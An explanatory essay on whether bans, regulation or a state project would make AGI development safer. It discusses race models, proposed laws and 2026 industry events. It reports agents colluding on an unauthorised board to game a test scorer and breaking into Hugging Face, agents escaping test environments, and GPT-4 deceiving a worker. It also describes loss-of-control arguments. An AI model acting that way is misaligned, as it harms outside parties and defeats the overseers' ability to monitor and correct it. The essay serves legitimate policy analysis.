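# Bans, regulation or a state project: does government action on AGI improve safety?

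## What are the routes, and what counts as safer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments have three main ways to intervene. They can ban the work, set binding rules for the companies, or take charge of the work themselves, much as the United States ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. Each route has supporters who expect it to make advanced AI less dangerous and critics who expect it to make things worse. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "safer".

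### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary, which matters for drafting laws. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Aguirre's own definition combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), all at or above the level of top humans. A chess program is highly intelligent in this sense but has almost no generality. Under this definition, a government could restrict only systems that are high on all three and leave other very capable tools alone.

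Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, though since September 2026 the US administration has used the word for AI of any kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. A computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the system scores well on a training task. The makers can't explain how the resulting system works, because nobody can read a rule or a purpose from billions of numbers. This is why alignment, or making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, is still a research problem.

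Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in operations. Governments care about it because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and officials can track the chips. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule or ban applies. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

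At the end of 2026, a few private companies build the frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five top developers, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, about 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. China has more contenders with less money. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a rotating cast of dozens in China. Many Chinese firms release open-weight models, which anyone can download.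 The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Chinese models up to nine months behind, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking skills alone.

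### Three routes and a baseline

The usual baseline is light government involvement, where private companies develop AI at whatever pace they choose while officials mostly watch, advise and collect voluntary promises. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this arrangement "Light-Touch" and describe it as similar to the world at the time. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly reports that, with Biden's order gone, the United States had no binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development that year. New laws in the European Union and bills in the US Congress have since begun to change this baseline.

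A ban is a legal prohibition on developing AI above some level, and a pause or moratorium is a ban meant to end. The argument for a ban is that a system nobody builds cannot escape control or fall into the wrong hands. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favour this route and divide it into two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI work and stop it on demand. Later, they would use it to halt that work worldwide until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher think might take decades. One practical advantage of the two stages is that a government that doubts the danger might still want to be able to stop.

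Regulation leaves development in private hands under binding rules. Reporting duties give officials early notice of what a company is training. Licensing goes further by barring a company from training or releasing a model without official approval. Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand. Aguirre would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was negligent, on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would shield more limited tools from it. Under his proposal, the most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before development began. Supporters of such rules hope to keep the benefits of commercial AI while deterring developers from cutting corners.

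A state project is AGI development that a government directs, whether or not it owns the laboratories. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One argument that such a project would be safer is that it would have no domestic rival to outrun, and a single chain of command could order safeguards across all of it. Another is that protecting model weights from theft by a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help, a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

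One of these routes can gradually turn into another. A government might first require companies to report large training runs, then require approval for them, then make approval steadily harder to get. If officials never grant a licence, the licensing rule works as a ban, even if the wording of the law has not changed. Closing frontier development to private companies amounts to a ban if nobody else may do it either, and to a state project if only the state may. For the excluded companies, the effect is much the same.

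Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the United States could in effect ban private rivals to a state project without any statute that mentions AI. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industrial supplies towards national defence. If the government used it to claim most of the advanced chips, nobody else would have enough to train a frontier model. Whether Congress and the courts would accept such a broad reading of the act is disputed.

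Even people who strongly prefer one route often combine it with others. Aguirre's programme bans everything above hard compute caps and applies liability and graded rules below them. The state project that Hastings-Woodhouse sketches includes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs, so the board could impose a pause. Barnett and Scher treat their scenarios partly as stages. Light government involvement could give way to a national project, whose leaders could turn to an international halt if they found their approach too dangerous. Some disagreements over whether to choose a ban or a state project are therefore about which should come first.

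Many of these proposals are older than the technology. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) for "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but Joy recognized that compliance is harder to check when forbidden and legitimate work look alike, as they do in commercial technologies. Max More's reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed the idea as unrealistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave a reason for pessimism in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. One well-funded group can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority,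 and halting it tends to take everyone. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed existing proposals, from doing nothing to outlawing AGI. They supported regulation, largely because an AGI arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes, and rejected relinquishment because they knew of no comparable general-purpose technology that people had permanently given up. Their survey covers state regulatory agencies and public funding for research into safe AGI, but has no heading for a government that builds AGI itself.

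### Four kinds of harm

Barnett and Scher sort the possible catastrophes into four kinds, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the standard argument for this risk to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It holds that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system has reason to seek both, and people may be in the way even if the system isn't hostile. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Others doubt this, including Blay Whitby, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite as holding that such systems would have no particular motive to act against people. The risk depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on that question.

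In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. The standard example is a small group that gets help making a biological weapon. The risk depends mainly on how many people can get access to a capable model with its safeguards removed, which is why discussions of misuse so often cover the theft of weights and the release of open-weight models.

War between states could start before anyone builds AGI. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage has a reason to strike while it still can, whether or not the rival's system would have worked. Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Miller's argument that the country losing the race might even accept nuclear retaliation to stop the winner.

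The remaining harm is power concentration, in which so few people control advanced AI that others can no longer check them. Barnett and Scher use a slightly broader category that includes any lasting lock-in of bad values or conditions. Their main example is a stable global dictatorship. Aguirre worries at least as much about companies. If a handful of firms ran most economic activity through their AI systems, they might take over governments, or governments might take over them, and ordinary people would have little leverage in either case.

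Aguirre points out that even if researchers solved alignment and prevented loss of control, many of the other dangers would remain. Success could increase the risk of power concentration, since a perfectly obedient system would serve a would-be dictator more reliably than soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders.

A measure can therefore lower the risk of one harm and raise the risk of another. If a government moved all frontier work into one heavily guarded laboratory, thieves and terrorists would find the models harder to get, so the risk of misuse would fall. But rival states would face a secret programme under a foreign government's command, so the risk of war would rise. Barnett and Scher's ratings of a US national project follow the same pattern. Whether the laboratory would make the world safer depends on the size of the two changes, and there is no neutral formula for comparing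 them.

Safety in this sense also leaves out much that people reasonably care about. A long halt would delay whatever medicines and wealth advanced AI might bring, a delay that Barnett and Scher accept, so someone could agree that a ban is the safest course and still oppose it.

### Compared with what?

A measure improves safety if the world is safer with it than without it. By this standard, a law can be an improvement even if it leaves the world in serious danger, and a law that looks cautious can do harm if the work it stops would have been more careful than the work that replaces it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Hughes, who expects that a prohibition would only move the technology to other countries. They add that limits in one country may encourage others to go faster. The comparison therefore has to include all AI systems, even those built where the law does not apply.

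Whether a ban improves safety depends partly on what would happen without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if a government does nothing. A ban that holds would cut it to 2 percent. A ban that fails would raise it to 15 percent by driving the work to more reckless developers. On these figures, the ban improves safety only if its chance of holding is above about 38 percent. Someone who accepts both figures for the ban, but thinks companies left alone would create a risk of only 5 percent, should favor the ban only if that chance is above about 77 percent.

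Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how light government involvement could remain stable. They expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a licensing law passed now might be a state project started in a hurry a few years later. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a state project run without enough caution or security could damage national security more than leaving development with the companies would.

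## Why not leave safety to the companies?

A government that leaves AI developers alone is relying on them to be careful enough voluntarily. If they were, a ban, a licensing law or a state project would do little to improve safety. The main reason to doubt it is that a company bears the losses from its own caution, while the benefits are spread across everyone. A company that holds back a model for more testing loses sales and perhaps its lead. If a rushed model causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, including people who never used it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, as when a factory dumps waste into a river other people drink from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the equivalent for AI, in which two teams seeking wealth or power take risks that society would call irresponsible, and may do so even if both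 understand the danger.

Self-interest can fail to stop a company from causing a catastrophe, even one large enough to ruin the company too. The best-known model of an AI race shows how this can happen.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

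Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Nobody in this model gains by pushing harm onto outsiders, because a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else.

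Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them the lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap in capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

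s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, because any more care would give the follower a reason to pass it. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses 1, the maximum safety level.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

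In the 60 percent case, both teams would gain from a deal. Without one, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If the follower promised to stay behind and the leader took full precautions, the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But once the leader had slowed down, the follower could break its promise, win with a safety level just under 0.8 and collect nearly 0.8. The leader can foresee this, so it doesn't slow down. The basic argument for a government to step in is that it could hold both teams to the deal.

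Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because they tend to shrink the leader's lead. Suppose that enmity is 1 and every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The leader's safety then equals its lead. Going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth, which raises the average chance of disaster from 67 percent to 83 percent. The risk falls if capability counts for more in the race relative to precautions, since a team then gains little by cutting precautions.

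The paper's least expected result is that, under the same assumptions, the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 50 if neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also adds risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and these effects balance at a safety level of 0.5. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

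In the model, information about who is ahead can be dangerous, but this is a poor argument against making companies report on their safety work, because the teams never exchange information about precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capability can damage the trust that an agreement would need. They suggest merging teams and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries. The case for merging teams is also an argument for a state project.

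### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to each other, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a longer race in which every firm's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and firms can hold back as long as their rivals do. Such an informal agreement is harder to sustain when firms can keep new systems hidden for longer before release. A firm is then more tempted to break the agreement, because it can build a bigger lead before its rivals find out and respond.

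In the model, precautions affect a team's progress only by slowing it down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that developers need some kinds of safety just to make an AI work in the real world. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator. The model may also be too optimistic, since it assumes that full precautions remove all risk. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a team with no rivals could still cause a disaster.

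Companies' incentives also depend on who suffers when things go wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a careless developer may lose its own winnings but its rivals keep theirs, which gives a developer a reason to be careful. Some ordinary product failures are like this, but the harm from losing control of a very capable system would not be limited to its developer.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the race model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The result suggests that a developer's caution depends on its position in the race as well as its attitude to risk, though company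 executives may behave differently from players in a simplified game.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on what the agents did and why.

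OpenAI had given each agent a hacking test in its own isolated environment. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

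Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the direct damage was small, but argues that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He also warns against treating the break-in as one company's failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

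There is some evidence that competition helped to cause the incident, which would support the case against leaving safety to companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols in response, according to the opening of the investigation, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

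That is close to the trade-off in the race model, but the evidence does not fully connect it to the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release, so a release deadline may not have affected it directly. The outside researchers can't settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards had worked. The weak security may also have come partly from ordinary carelessness in a fast-growing company, which might have persisted without any rivals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, traces internal complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the commercial race was much less intense.

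### One company slows down

If competition prevents caution, a company that slows down alone should weaken its own position and achieve little. Anthropic provided a partial test in November 2026. As Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and it moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety-related projects.

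Extra time can help in two ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while a developer's most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. A developer about to cross that level needs to be able to stop, and extra time can allow it to. A slower pace also gives researchers longer to study systems at each level of capability before the next one arrives.

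The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continued its research during the delay.

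Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to that rule while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Both results depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they are not independent checks on each other. Still, both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei's September essay says could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies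 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates leave out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of work on security could prevent the theft of a model even if the next generation arrives on almost the same date. The delay also shows that a company can slow down somewhat without a law requiring it.

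In the race model, a narrow lead leaves a company little room for caution. Amodei's view of a six-week pause fits that model. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

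Under Amodei's plan, similarly, Anthropic would voluntarily give outside evaluators employee-like access, but common limits on the pace of progress would require the rest of the industry to take part, and some coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles. An established company might benefit from rules that burden its competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. The employees' statement is harder to explain that way, because signatories from several competing firms can't all expect to gain at each other's expense.

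### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the summer's incidents was to ask the companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the board should oversee the arrangement and make sure the company fixes any problems.

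The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

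The original document set no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

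An outside auditor could improve safety at a company where executives dismiss warnings from their own staff. But the Accord does little to reduce the incentive to race. The December standards are internal, so a company under pressure can set them low, and it faces no legal penalty for missing them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually narrow the differences between companies, but no Chinese developer signed the Accord.

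### Can competition raise standards?

Companies also compete for customers, who generally don't want products that hack strangers or leak their data. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." If buyers reward careful developers, competition could raise safety standards. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's offer to embed outside evaluators.

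*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes reputation in a race model. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but if the public finds out that a developer has ignored precautions, nobody adopts its products. Suppose an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a safe rival. It gets two thirds of the market if its conduct stays hidden and nothing if the public finds out, whereas two safe developers would get half each. Ignoring precautions therefore lowers a developer's expected market share when the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing the race first, and a large enough prize would raise the threshold.

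The prospect of liability also gives companies a financial reason to listen to their staff. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, expects the ignored warnings at OpenAI to be the leading exhibit in any lawsuit over its agents, and he expects punitive damages to be high. Liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it has and a court can't award damages until after the harm.

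Events in 2026 support part of this argument. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release another, GPT-6.1 Astra. No statute required these expensive steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

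However, OpenAI took these steps after the attack, and the private warnings months earlier had not been enough to prompt them. Independent researchers who found security flaws at the company told the New York Times that it initially dismissed their reports too. Concern for its reputation seems to have led OpenAI to address what outsiders could see. Investors may not have been very alarmed. Basu notes that on the day the Times published its investigation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An asking price is only weak evidence of what investors will pay, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected them to punish it.

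Customers also have little ability to police the systems that caused the trouble in July. They can compare the products they use, but they could not test an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so a model can harm outsiders before customers have a chance to reject it.

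## Would a ban make AI development safer if it held?

A ban can cover prototypes that never leave the laboratory, which customers can't police. If a ban holds and every developer it covers obeys, nobody will build a system more dangerous than existing ones while it lasts, though people can still misuse those. Unless the ban is permanent, its value depends mostly on the state of the world when it ends.

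### The argument for a halt

MIRI argues that superintelligence may be close and that nobody knows how to align it, or how to check whether a finished system is aligned. Barnett and Scher expect AI smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error. After a plane crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the next plane is safer. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it, so they might not get another chance after the first serious failure. MIRI therefore wants a halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can build superintelligence safely.

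Much of the disagreement is about whether the first failure would be final. People survived the Hugging Face break-in and learned from it, and if AI improves gradually there may be many more such warnings before anything irreversible happens. Supporters of a halt answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A system that can't overpower its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more power. No experiment has settled this, but even a modest chance of an unrecoverable failure would justify a lot of delay.

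Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" before any halt, though much of its design is still open. Their list of unanswered questions includes which computing facilities officials would need to watch during a halt, and how governments and companies should respond to an AI emergency. They think the switch would also be useful against terrorism and geopolitical instability. But a government with the switch must still decide when to use it, and MIRI's own argument implies that officials who wait for an unmistakable sign of danger may wait too long.

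Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt. Under light government involvement, they rate loss of control and misuse as high and war as medium. These ratings are the judgments of two advocates and aren't based on a formal model. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt is "not a complete strategy", because people would still have to work out how to develop AI afterwards.

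### What the proposals would forbid

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No major developer agreed to pause, and no government imposed one.

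The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a narrower prohibition, covering only superintelligence and lasting until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. According to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, more than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article opposes the ban as a futile attempt to stop technological progress.

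The most detailed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

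The pause would apply to training runs above 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order and about half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

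### Does the bill separate banned systems from models on sale?

Developers can't reliably predict what a large training run will produce. If a law banned only finished superintelligence, a company could break it by accident and find out too late. Sanders and Casar would therefore also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which gives the law a safety margin. The difficulty is defining these characteristics broadly enough to provide a useful margin without outlawing products that millions of people already use.

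*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill fails this test. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

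Existing models have some of these abilities. The bill's sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason notes, "automate" has no such qualifier.

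A model needs even less capability to deceive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Any model that can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel arguably has the capacity to deceive, whether or not it tends to deceive its users.

The definition of superintelligence has a similar weakness. The sponsors' summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. The summary appeared on the day OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The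 introduced version is narrower because it requires a system to exceed human performance, but Aguirre's question about which humans to compare with still applies. A model can do better than an average adult at most written tasks but worse than specialists at many of them.

Read literally, the precursor list would also make much of the rest of the bill pointless. The department is supposed to issue charters for advanced systems once the temporary pause ends. But if nearly every advanced system can deceive people or speed up AI research, the permanent ban would leave the department little to charter. Casar probably doesn't intend this, since he has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

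Better drafting could remove much of the vagueness. The law could specify how much a system can speed up AI research, or help with a weapon beyond what a textbook offers, before it is banned, and have the department measure both. For deception, the department could test whether a model misleads its operators in realistic conditions. Such limits would be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are, but developers would at least know which systems were legal.

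### Chips and ideas pile up

A pause on training may not stop people from making chips or inventing better training methods, so when it ends, developers could use several years of progress in both at once. This is the "overhang" objection. Suppose, for illustration, that chips and methods each make training three times as powerful every year, or nine times together. If both continue as before during a two-year pause on large training runs, training can be 81 times as powerful when the pause ends. Developers would have reached that level by then anyway, so the pause has caused almost no delay, and researchers have lost the chance to study the systems in between.

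If the government also freezes the supply of chips, only methods improve. They improve ninefold over the two years, which equals one normal year of progress. The pause then delays AI development by one year and is followed by a smaller jump. A pause that stopped both chip growth and improvements in methods would delay it by the full two years.

A pause on training would also slow progress on methods, since researchers learn a lot from large training runs. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, though they would still want them to run existing models. So the worst case is unlikely. Governments could also lift the pause in steps, raising the compute threshold each time, so that a large stock of chips didn't cause a sudden leap in capability.

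Better methods also weaken a fixed compute threshold while it is still in force. If they cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 50, a training run just below 10^25 operations could match one that used to take 5 × 10^26. MIRI would also slow progress in chips and algorithms. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, concedes that useful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, but argues that people don't have to let that happen. Slowing this progress would deal with the overhang, but it is a much larger intervention than limiting a few companies' training runs.

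### Safety research without new frontier models

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, so a halt could limit safety researchers to studying the problems of older models. Researchers who had only the models of early 2023, for example, could not have studied anything like the Hugging Face break-in.

Supporters of a halt can reply that researchers are far from understanding existing models and have years of work left on them. A halt would also let companies move their best engineers from building new models to studying existing ones. This seems a good answer for a pause of a few years. It is weaker for a halt of several decades, because confidence about superintelligence may eventually require evidence from systems closer to it. If only new systems can supply that evidence, researchers under a complete halt might never meet the condition for ending it. Governments might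 then have to permit some tightly supervised experiments, which would make the halt more like licensing or a state project.

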